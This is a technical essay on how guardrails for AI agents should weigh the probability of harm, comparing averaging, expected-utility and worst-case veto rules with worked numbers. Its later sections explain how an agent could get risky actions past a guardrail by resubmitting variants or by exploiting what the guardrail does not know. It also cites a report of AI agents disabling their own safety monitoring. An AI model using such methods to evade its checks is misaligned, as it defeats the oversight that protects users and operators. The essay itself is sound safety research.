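As θ falls to zero, the smooth rule becomes a plain average over hypotheses, and disagreement between them no longer counts against an action. A guardrail that averages still needs a limit on harm. The average-harm veto uses the same limit C for every action, while an expected-utility rule sets each action's limit according to its usefulness and the severity of the harm. The two rules are easy to confuse because both weight harm by the posterior, but one can veto an action that the other allows.

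### The limit that the stakes imply

Suppose an action brings a benefit b whether or not it does harm, harm costs L, and abstaining is worth 0. Write h̄ for the action's average harm probability. The expected utility of acting is b − Lh̄, so the rule rejects the action when

$$\bar h>\frac{b}{L}$$

If harm would also wipe out the benefit, the limit is b/(b + L), which is almost the same when L is much larger than b.

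In the file example, hypothesis B is improbable but alarming, and the average harm probability is 0.00599. If the deletion has a benefit of 1, the verdict depends on L:

| Loss from harm, L | Limit b/L | Expected utility of deleting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −4.99 | Reject |

The verdict changes at an L of about 167. When L is 1,000, B accounts for 5 of the 5.99 in expected losses, although it has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. A designer who isn't ambiguity-averse may therefore still want to block this deletion if she thinks the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the deletion is useful.

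The same holds for other actions. If one hypothesis gives an action a 0.5 probability of harm and all the others predict none, that hypothesis is enough to block the action once its posterior probability exceeds 2b/L. This threshold is 2 per cent when L is 100 times b, and two in a million when L is a million times b. High stakes alone therefore produce much of the caution that designers might want from ambiguity aversion.

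If an action with a known harm probability of 0.00599 has the same benefit and loss as the deletion, expected utility gives both the same verdict at every L, so it can't justify accepting one and refusing the other.

High stakes can also make expected utility overcautious again. In the earlier example of eight million alarming copies of the true hypothesis, each copy gave one harmless action an average harm probability of about 0.00000006. Expected utility blocks all eight million actions if L is more than about 17 million times b. A ratio that large could be reasonable for a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

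### One belief and three decisions

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a guardrail for AI agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions. In its main example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent may reasonably use the address unchecked for some routine documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, even though its evidence about the address is the same in both cases.

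They prove that, under suitable conditions, as the loss from an error grows, the best decision changes from proceeding to checking, and then to abstaining without a check. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the address is wrong, a check gives the right answer nine times in ten, and the loss from checking is a tenth of the loss from abstaining. By their formulas, the agent should proceed if the loss from a wrong delivery would be less than about 3 times the loss from abstaining, check first if it would be between 3 and 72 times, and abstain straight away if it would be more than 72 times. Above 72, checking is no longer worthwhile because even a confirmed address would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong.

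In tests on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, the guardrail cut the rate of harmful approvals from 67 per cent to zero and let every safe action through. On a separate measure called raw harm, the rate fell from 69 to 7 per cent. These results don't isolate the effect of weighing the stakes, because the guardrail also has fixed limits. It approves an action only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining, the expected loss is no greater than a separate cap, and the probability of a loss above that cap is below a set level.

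### What a fixed limit gets wrong

A fixed C gives the same verdicts as expected utility only if b/L is the same for every action. Otherwise it can block an action whose benefits outweigh its risk. Suppose there is no ambiguity, so all hypotheses agree on each action's probability of harm, and harm would reduce utility by 1,000. An urgent repair with a benefit of 50 and a harm probability of 0.02 has an expected utility of 50 − 20 = 30, but an average-harm veto with C = 0.01 blocks it. The same veto allows the agent to rename some old log files for a benefit of 0.1 at a harm probability of 0.006, which has an expected utility of 0.1 − 6 = −5.9.

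A fixed limit can also make free information harmful. Operations researchers met this problem in the 1970s in chance-constrained programming, a method that looks for the best option among those whose probability of failure is below a set limit. An agent that pursues benefits behind an average-harm veto faces the same kind of problem. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information has a negative value. A reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, explains that both a sample and perfect information have negative value in this dilemma, and that perfect information is worth less than the sample.

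The earlier example of an unread log shows how this can happen. Reading the log will show that an action's harm probability is either 0.02 or zero, with equal chance, and C is 0.015. Let b be 3 and L be 200. Someone can read the whole log or run a quick scan, which detects 60 per cent of the bad logs and never gives a false alarm.

| Information | Expected benefit | Expected loss from harm | Expected utility |
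|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quick scan | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Whole log | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If we count only the benefits, the scan lowers the total and the whole log lowers it further, as in Blau's dilemma, because each piece of bad news leads to a veto and the harm the veto prevents isn't counted. Once we subtract the expected loss, more information is better.

The dilemma goes away here because C happens to equal b/L. If b were 6, the action would be worth taking even at a harm probability of 0.02, but the veto would still block it after bad news. Expected utility would be 4 if nobody read the log and 3 if somebody did, so even a designer who counted harm in full would want the log to stay unread. The earlier conclusion that averaging never gives her a reason to hide evidence therefore depends on the threshold C being equal to b/L.

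In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau re-examined whether chance-constrained problems are equivalent to maximising expected utility. He used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

### What expected utility avoids

An expected-utility rule can't approve an action before seeing the evidence if it would reject the action afterwards whatever the evidence showed, for the same reason that the average-harm veto can't. Good's theorem also applies, as long as whoever decides whether to look at free evidence uses the same utilities as the guardrail.

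An expected-utility veto can't forbid every option, because some option always has the highest expected utility. In the security patch example, with equal weights on the two hypotheses, the average harm probability is 0.025 for installing the patch and 0.0325 for abstaining. If the patch has no other effects that matter, installing it has the higher expected utility. An average-harm veto with a threshold of C = 0.02 would block the patch and leave the company with the higher risk.

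An agent can't get a risky action past this test by splitting it up, as it might with a fixed limit. If it divides the action into ten equal parts, each part has about a tenth of the harm probability and a tenth of the benefit, so the comparison with b/L gives the same result.

However, a guardrail that uses expected utility can still block the evidence that would correct it if it considers each action alone. Suppose the agent proposes a similar file deletion every week, with b = 1 and L = 500. The first deletion has an expected utility of about −2, so the guardrail rejects it and every later one. But a plan to delete files weekly for a year, stopping at the first sign of harm, has an expected utility of about 20. The plan gains about 25 if A is true and loses about 500 if B is true, but B has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. A designer who wants this advantage of expected utility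 has to apply the rule to whole plans, which requires the guardrail to predict much further ahead.

### The Scientist AI guardrail of 2025

Bengio's research programme has proposed several guardrails, and they treat disagreement between hypotheses differently. Bengio and colleagues based one of them on the Scientist AI, a planned system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. The guardrail would check another AI's output in three steps:

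1. Find the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. Estimate the probability that the output violates at least one of them.
3. Reject the output if that probability is above a threshold.

The words "at least one" make this stricter than it may look. Suppose a company forbids its agent to disrupt customers. On one reading that means causing an outage, and on another it means changing customers' bills. An action has a 0.02 chance of causing an outage and a 0.03 chance of changing some bills, and it never does both. If the readings are equally plausible, the three ways of combining them give:

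| Rule | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| Average over readings | 0.025 |
| Worst case over readings | 0.03 |
| At least one reading violated | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.04, only the "at least one" rule blocks the action. It is even more cautious than taking the worst case, because it adds up the different ways the action might break the rule.

The proposal favours averaging over competing explanations of the facts. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to use the overall probability of harm instead of arbitrarily relying on one explanation. A hypothesis about what a program does would be weighted at 1 per cent if its probability were 1 per cent, whereas a plausible reading of the safety rule would get full weight.

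The proposal also describes estimating "the expected probability of harm" across interpretations, which would be an average, so it doesn't settle on a single formula. In the short term, it plans to fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail that estimates bounds on worst-case scenarios. The long-term version would be trained from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior.

### LawZero's guardrail of 2026

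In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, and several universities described a guardrail that averages over both facts and interpretations. It uses a predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Before the system releases one of the predictor's answers, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld.

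The comparison uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of that number. For a harmful event H in a context c, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta=\bigl[\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})\bigr]_+$$

where Q is the predictor's probability and the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least κ, a margin set by the designer. Because Δ is never below zero, a margin of exactly zero would withhold every answer, even one that made harm less likely.

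Bengio and colleagues say that the designer should choose the margin "conservatively to account for estimation error". The predictor only approximates the posterior, so the increase in risk under the posterior may be larger than the predictor's estimate. Suppose a designer will accept an increase of 0.7 in log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds, and each of the two log-odds estimates may be off by 0.2. Their difference may then be off by 0.4, so the margin can be at most 0.3. If each estimate could be off by more than 0.35, no positive margin would be safe.

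This margin doesn't make the guardrail ambiguity-averse. If two answers have the same average harm probability and are equally risky to withhold, the guardrail treats them alike, however much the harm probability of one varies across hypotheses. A dangerous reading of a safety rule raises Δ in proportion to its posterior weight, whereas under the "at least one" rule it would count in full.

With equal weights, the log-odds of harm are about −3.66 if the company installs the security patch and −3.39 if it abstains. Installing it lowers the log-odds by 0.27, so Δ is zero and the patch passes at any positive κ, whereas the worst-case veto blocked it.

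This use of the rule goes beyond its intended purpose, because Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe default. They say that if abstaining carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a cautious fallback action.

Using log-odds also makes this rule quite different from expected utility. At small probabilities, Δ measures the proportional increase in risk rather than the amount added. With κ at 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million. It would release one that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.011, although this adds a thousand times as much risk. If the harm and the benefits were the same in both cases, expected utility would never favour releasing only the second answer.

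When withholding is completely safe, its log-odds of harm are minus infinity, so any risk from acting would be an infinite increase. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by raising very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, but the designer's choice of minimum can then decide the verdict. If leaving the old files alone is harmless, deleting them raises the log-odds by about 1.8 with a minimum of 0.001. With a minimum of 0.01, both probabilities become 0.01, and Δ is zero.

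Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, all of them would pass at κ = 0.1, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 0.0001 to about 0.015. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. Someone still has to show that the rule for single answers keeps the system within that limit.

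### Different guarantees

The table compares how the three proposals treat an action.

| | Worst-case veto, 2025 | Scientist AI guardrail, 2025 | LawZero guardrail, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure it uses | Highest harm probability in the credible set | Probability of violating at least one plausible reading | Rise in the log-odds of average harm, compared with withholding |
| Effect of an alarming but improbable hypothesis about the facts | Can block the action alone if it is in the set | Counts by its weight | Counts by its weight |
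| Effect of an alarming reading of the safety rule | Can block the action alone if it is in the set | Counts in full if plausible | Counts by its weight |

The theorem behind the worst-case veto bounds the true probability of harm, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the credible set. The 2026 theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically hides risks. This bound is the largest share of such predictors among untrained networks with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

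Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes and the training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration. Real mistakes may have a common cause, and nobody can calculate either number directly.

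The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the truth. If the posterior gives too little weight to a real hazard, an honest predictor will too. The theorem therefore can't replace the worst-case guarantee for someone who mainly worries that an improbable hypothesis is right.

### When the minority is right

That worry is the main objection to averaging. In the committee example, one member of ten was right to put the probability of harm at 0.3, but the average was only 0.03.

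Expected utility has a partial answer, because high stakes lower the limit. If harm is more than 33 times as bad as the action is useful, the one member's estimate is enough to block the action. More generally, the average is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own contribution to it. If w\* and h\* are the posterior and harm probability of the truth, any action that passes must satisfy

$$h^{*}\le\frac{\bar h}{w^{*}}\le\frac{b}{L\,w^{*}}$$

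Suppose the truth had a prior of 0.2. By the share-price argument, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.01. In that case, the true harm probability of any approved action is at most 100b/L. This bound is 1, and so sets no limit, when L is 100 times b, and it is 0.01 when L is 10,000 times b.

So a designer can get a worst-case guarantee from an average by setting the limit low enough. But then she must also reject well-understood actions with a harm probability of only 0.001, which a worst-case veto with C = 0.01 would allow. If she is willing to accept those known risks, a very low limit on the average is a clumsy way to guard against unknown ones.

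A defender of averaging can add that a large L already represents how bad a one-off catastrophe would be. That leaves distrust of the weights as the main reason to depart from the average.

### Where the weights come from

Some distrust is reasonable. Both Scientist AI papers favour priors that give longer descriptions less weight, but the length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. Suppose B has a posterior of 0.01 in one language, and its description is three bits longer in another. Switching to the second language lowers its posterior to about 0.0013 and the average harm probability of the file deletion from 0.006 to 0.0016. If L is 500 times b, the verdict changes from rejection to approval. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 proposal that how to choose the language is an important question.

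Data can't correct a poor prior if the hypotheses predict the same observations. The worst-case veto has this problem too, since B would also drop out of the credible set at α = 0.01. But with the worst-case veto, unlike with averaging, a designer can fix this by lowering α until B is back in the set, after which B's exact weight doesn't matter.

The 2026 paper describes its prior as "epistemically neutral", meaning that hypotheses gain or lose weight only according to how well they explain the data. This helps address the worry that a predictor might favour hypotheses because of the effects of its answers. But neutrality doesn't show that 1 per cent is the right weight for B, and the paper acknowledges that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong.

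A designer can work out how wrong the weights would have to be to change the verdict. When L is 100 times b, the deletion passes as long as B's posterior is below about 1.8 per cent. If the people who know the server give estimates from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, their disagreement doesn't change the verdict. If their estimates run from 1 to 3 per cent, the average shouldn't settle the matter, and it would be better to find out whether anything still uses the files.

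### Putting numbers on benefits and losses

Expected utility also requires someone to state b and L, and people may disagree about both. It is hard even to put a lost photograph and a leaked password on the same scale.

A fixed threshold involves these judgements too, because any choice of C implies a ratio between the two. Expected utility requires the designer to state that ratio, so other people can object to it. Wang and colleagues make the task manageable by sorting failures into a few kinds, such as sending something to the wrong recipient or breaking a policy, and using training examples to estimate how bad most of them are. This works for routine mistakes, but there are no training examples of a catastrophe.

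A more serious difficulty is that the agent often knows the most about what its action is for. If the guardrail accepts the agent's own estimate of the benefit, the agent has a reason to exaggerate. With L at 1,000, the guardrail vetoes the file deletion if it uses the true benefit of 1, but allows it if it accepts the agent's claim that the benefit is 6. A fixed limit on harm is useful here because it doesn't depend on claims about benefits.

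I think this is the best argument for keeping a fixed limit even in a guardrail that otherwise uses expected utility. Wang and colleagues' guardrail combines the two by requiring an action to be worth its expected loss and to stay within fixed limits. But it will sometimes refuse an urgent repair that is worth the risk. A company could let a person approve such exceptions, as long as she can judge the benefit without asking the agent.

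## Wrong hypotheses and manipulated odds

Averaging over hypotheses works well if the true one is on the list with a reasonable weight, and if nobody has picked the action to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Defenders of worst-case rules doubt both conditions, and these doubts are a better reason for such rules than a preference for known odds.

### When the weights are badly wrong

Suppose that hypothesis B is true in the file example, so another program does depend on the files and the deletion has a 0.5 probability of causing harm. The designer's prior was poor, though, and B has a posterior of 0.0002 instead of 0.01. With C = 0.01, the guardrails give these verdicts:

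| Rule | Harm figure it uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average-harm veto | 0.0011 | Allow |
| Smooth veto, θ = 10 | 0.0039 | Allow |
| Smooth veto, θ = 50 | 0.33 | Reject |
| Worst-case veto, α = 0.01 | 0.001 | Allow |
| Worst-case veto, α = 0.0001 | 0.5 | Reject |

An expected-utility rule would also allow the deletion unless harm was more than about 910 times as bad as the deletion was useful.

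The worst-case veto with the smaller α gives the right answer here, even though B's weight is fifty times too low. At α = 0.01, it gives the same wrong answer as the average. A designer has to choose α before she knows how wrong her prior is.

The smooth veto at θ = 50 also catches the danger. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, explain why such a rule suits someone who distrusts her prior. They start from a baseline prior and look for the alternative that would make the decision maker worst off, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline. The penalty is proportional to relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data that come from another. The result is the exponential smooth rule, with a smaller penalty corresponding to a higher θ. In the original example, where B has a weight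 of 1 per cent, a θ of 10 means acting as if B had a weight of 60 per cent.

Hansen and Miao also solve a version in which both the hypotheses and their weights may be wrong. The answer then depends only on the averaged probabilities, so disagreement between hypotheses no longer matters. A designer therefore has to decide which mistake she is worried about. She should penalise disagreement if she is worried about the weights, but if she is worried about the hypotheses, she should also be wary of actions that seem fairly safe under all of them.

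### When no hypothesis is true

If B is missing from the list, every rule in the table uses a figure of 0.001 and allows the deletion. An average, a smooth score and a maximum all lie between the lowest and highest harm probabilities on the list, so none of them can reflect a danger that no listed hypothesis predicts.

This is a realistic worry. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* points out that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so we can't expect any workable list of hypotheses to include a complete and exact description of that world.

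More data may not help if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then settles on the listed hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. These predict the observations better than the others on the list, but they may predict harm poorly.

In an invented example, a log records each night whether a backup finishes on time. The true probability that it does is 0.5, and the true probability that a certain deletion causes harm is 0.3.

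| | Chance that the backup is on time | Harm probability of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis D | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Hypothesis E | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Neither hypothesis is true, but E is right about the harm. D is closer to the truth about the backups, so the log entries gradually shift the odds towards D. If the two start equally probable, the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 in favour of D after about 69 nights, and E is then about to leave the credible set at α = 0.01. With α = 0.0001, E stays in the set for about 138 nights. A smaller α therefore only delays the approval of a dangerous action.

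The guarantee fails here because its proof assumes the true hypothesis is on the list. The proof relies on 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior not rising on average. For E, the same figure starts at 2 and averages about 2.1 after one night. It keeps rising on average, so E's posterior can fall towards zero.

The worst-case veto still has one advantage over averaging when the list of hypotheses is wrong. It blocks an action if a single credible hypothesis predicts enough harm, even if that hypothesis is false and has little weight. In the example, it would block the deletion for about the first two months, while the average-harm veto with C = 0.01 would allow it from about night 52.

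Bengio and colleagues instead suggest looking for limits on harm that need only partial explanations. A person considering a dangerous step can give a plausible explanation of what might go wrong without explaining everything else. A guardrail that could do the same might not need any hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly, but how to prove such limits is still an open problem.

### Adding distributions near the listed ones

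Economists have also tried to build distrust of the list into the decision rule. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish "structured" models, which someone has proposed for a scientific or practical reason, from "unstructured" ones, which are merely other probability distributions. The decision maker suspects that all her structured models are wrong. She therefore considers every distribution, but penalises each one according to its distance from the nearest structured model. In their main example, the value of an option f is

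$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Bigl\{E_p[u(f)]+\lambda\,\min_{q\in Q}R(p\,\|\,q)\Bigr\}$$

where Q is the set of structured models, R is relative entropy and p can be any distribution. A lower λ makes distant distributions cheaper, so it represents more fear that the models are wrong. The extra distributions form what the paper calls a "protective belt" around the list.

If λ is infinite, only the listed models count and the formula becomes ordinary maxmin. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that within this family, maxmin is the only rule that is neutral towards misspecification, meaning that whenever the listed models agree on which of two options is better, the rule ranks them the same way. Maxmin is averse to ambiguity about which model is right, but it assumes that one of them is good enough. The worst-case veto makes the same assumption, so it doesn't address the concern of a designer who chooses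 it because she fears the list is incomplete.

The belt is easy to add to a guardrail. With a utility of −1 for harm and a value of −C for abstention, the formula rejects an action when

$$\max_i\,h_i>\frac{e^{C/\lambda}-1}{e^{1/\lambda}-1}$$

where hᵢ is the harm probability under hypothesis i. This is the worst-case veto with a stricter threshold. For C = 0.01, the thresholds are:

| λ | Highest harm probability that still passes |
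|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.00035 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 |

Suppose hypothesis A is the only one on the list, so the file deletion has a listed harm probability of 0.001. At λ = 0.2, the distribution that determines the score gives harm a probability of about 0.13. Subtracting a penalty of about 0.10 for its distance from A leaves a score of about 0.03, so the guardrail rejects the deletion. At λ = 0.5, the score is about 0.003 and the deletion passes.

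When harm is a yes-or-no event, the theory amounts to a margin of safety, so a designer who distrusts her list can lower C instead of searching through extra distributions. The margin also holds when the agent splits the work into small pieces. If the agent divides the deletion into 100 batches and the designer divides C by 100, the limit for each batch is about a hundredth of the original limit. The smooth veto, by contrast, comes close to plain averaging when the pieces are small.

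But the margin can't make up for a missing hypothesis. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that allows an event the listed model rules out, so if every listed hypothesis gives an action no chance of harm, the action passes at every λ. The margin also applies to all actions alike, so it doesn't distinguish actions that the hypotheses describe well from those they describe badly. It suits a list that is roughly right, but it rejects many safe actions.

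### Robustness without a veto on everything

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Nehring (2009) argues that someone who doesn't know the right prior should aim for robust choices, which is different from avoiding ambiguity. He explains the difference with a version of Pascal's wager. A man can live a secular life or follow one of many rival faiths. If he follows a faith and its god exists, he is 19 units better off than in a secular life. If its god doesn't exist, he is 1 unit worse off. A faith is therefore worth following only if its god has more than a 5 per cent chance of existing.

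If only one faith were on offer, the man might reasonably give it more than a 5 per cent chance. But if there are more than twenty, with equal evidence for each, they can't all have a chance that high. Any argument for picking one would support the others equally well, so he has no sound reason to pick any. Nehring concludes that he should live a secular life. Whether a choice is robust therefore depends on the whole set of options.

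The same reasoning counts against a worst-case veto that checks one action at a time. In the example of eight million alarming copies of the true hypothesis, the guardrail blocks eight million actions, yet at most one of the warnings can be true. If each action has a benefit of 1 and the harm would be a loss of a million, allowing all of them gains at least seven million whichever hypothesis is right. So if we compare allowing all the actions with blocking them all, allowing them is better even in the worst case. If the harm would be a loss of a billion, allowing them all would be worse under each of the alarming hypotheses, and blocking them all might be justified.

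### The trap bandit

The infra-Bayesian paper compares worst-case and averaging agents in an experiment with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, with a penalty of 1,000.

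The worst-case agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but it has no prior over whether the world is risky and plans for whichever kind of world is worse. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. Some are greedy and always take the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. The table gives each agent's regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true world and follows the best policy.

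| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior on a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
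| 1% | Worst-case | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior put the risk at only 1 per cent. In mostly safe worlds, its median shortfall in reward was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

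These figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The regrets in mostly risky worlds are nearly all multiples of 9.6, which must be the regret from pulling the trapped arm once. If a catastrophe has probability p, that regret is 0.3 − (0.7 − 1,000p), so p is 0.01. The highest regret, 960, then comes from pulling the trapped arm 100 times, the length of a run. Over 100 pulls, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent for the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior.

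With p at 0.01, an agent that gives the risky world a probability of r expects 0.7 − 10r from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it should avoid the better-paying arm when r is above 4 per cent. A greedy Bayesian that starts with r at 10 or 50 per cent should behave much like the worst-case agent once it has learned which arm pays more. The prior in the experiment was wrong by a factor of 99, and it also happened to be below the 4 per cent threshold.

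So the experiment shows that a worst-case agent is safe from one particular error, putting the risk below 4 per cent when it is really much higher. It doesn't show that worst-case planning beats a Bayesian with a reasonable prior. In mostly safe worlds, the agent's caution makes it pull the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. If the risk is 1 per cent, the better arm is worth 0.6 per pull on average, even with catastrophes included, so the agent loses about 30 in reward over a run by being cautious.

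A designer who finds a 1 per cent risk of this catastrophe unacceptable may think that a penalty of 1,000 is too small. If the penalty were above 4,000, a greedy Bayesian with a 1 per cent prior would also avoid the trap.

The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the risky world is missing from an agent's list of hypotheses. All the agents had it on their lists, and without it the worst-case agent would have walked into the trap like the others. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical post on the theory, calls the general guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though it describes the approach as a plausible step towards handling worlds that are not on the list.

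### When somebody else sets the odds

The other reason for worst-case rules is that an opponent may have influenced the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who trace Ellsberg's choices to a habit learned from rigged bets, think caution is rational only when an opponent can manipulate the odds.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in support. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't were averse to it. This suggests that confusion plays a large part in the aversion, although several of the theorists who showed it in Ellsberg's tests could certainly multiply probabilities. They also repeat the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice that when the odds are hard to assess, an investor should ask how much she knows compared with the other side. If both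 are equally ignorant, the uncertainty is no reason to refuse the deal.

The infra-Bayesian paper has an example in which worst-case choice is plainly right if an opponent sets the odds. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values at every step. The worst-case agent keeps pulling the second arm because its lowest possible probability is higher. It does so even if the first has paid better for a long time, since an opponent might be raising the first arm's odds to lure it into switching. An expected-utility maximiser who believed in such an opponent would make the same choice, and if no opponent exists, the worst-case agent is ignoring useful evidence.

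A guardrail is usually in the position of someone offered a bet. The agent picks the proposal, often after comparing many alternatives, and may have information that the guardrail lacks. A designer also can't assume that the agent will leave the guardrail alone. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models have weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks.

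### How selection biases an estimate

Even without hostile intent, an agent can get a dangerous action approved by trying several versions of it. Suppose an action's true harm probability is 0.02, and the guardrail's estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03, so it is unbiased. With a threshold of C = 0.015, the guardrail approves the action half the time. It does so only when its estimate is 0.01, so every approved action of this kind is twice as dangerous as the guardrail calculated. If the agent can submit ten versions, each with an independent error, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9 per cent.

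Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the option that wins a comparison tends to have scored well partly by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size for errors that follow a bell curve. If an option is really one standard error worse than the cut-off, its estimates in the cases where it passes are too favourable by about 1.53 standard errors on average. For a guardrail with a cut-off of C = 0.01 and a standard error of 0.005, an action with a harm probability of 0.015 would pass 16 per cent of the time, and its estimated harm probability in those cases would average about 0.007.

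The effect also appeared in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Bayes' rule corrects this bias in principle by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar actions. If their average harm probability is 0.02 and their true probabilities vary about as much as the estimates err, an estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.015. An average-harm veto with accurate posterior weights already includes this correction, so an agent that knows no more than the guardrail can't bias it by choosing among actions. The correction is harder to get right in practice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a rule of this kind did no better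 over whole runs than keeping every version that scored higher.

Testing on fresh data may not reveal the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on randomly collected data and passes a test on separate data, yet the option it recommends is worthless because the optimiser selects it from the one region where the model is wrong. A guardrail could have the same weakness. If it judged 999 out of 1,000 actions correctly and mistakenly rated the other one harmless, it would be 99.9 per cent accurate in a random test, but an agent that preferred that action would propose it every time.

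### Worst cases or a model of the proposer

If the guardrail calculates its probabilities exactly and the true hypothesis stays in the credible set, the agent can't weaken the worst-case veto by searching through many actions, because the veto's guarantee covers every action at once. If the calculations contain errors, the veto only lengthens the agent's search. Suppose five hypotheses each give an estimate of 0.01 or 0.03, with both equally likely and independent errors, and the guardrail uses the highest. An action then passes only if all five estimates are 0.01, which has a probability of 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2 for a single hypothesis. The agent succeeds 27 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 96 per cent with a hundred. If the hypotheses share their errors, as they would if one neural network produced all the estimates, using the highest estimate adds almost no protection.

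Averaging several estimates works better than taking the highest one. If the guardrail made ten independent estimates of a single version and used their mean, it would approve that version only about 5 per cent of the time. Limiting how often an agent may resubmit similar actions would also help.

An agent that knows more than the guardrail is a different problem, because the proposal is then evidence in itself. Suppose a company has thousands of batches of old files, and other programs depend on 1 per cent of them. The guardrail can't tell which, so it gives hypothesis B a weight of 1 per cent for any batch. A well-meaning agent that can't tell either picks a batch at random. A hostile agent that can tell picks one that is in use. The average harm probability of the deletion then depends on how likely the guardrail thinks it is that the agent is hostile and informed:

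| Chance that the agent is hostile and informed | Chance that the files are in use, given the proposal | Average harm probability | Verdict at C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.006 | Allow |
| 1% | 2% | 0.011 | Reject |
| 10% | 11% | 0.055 | Reject |

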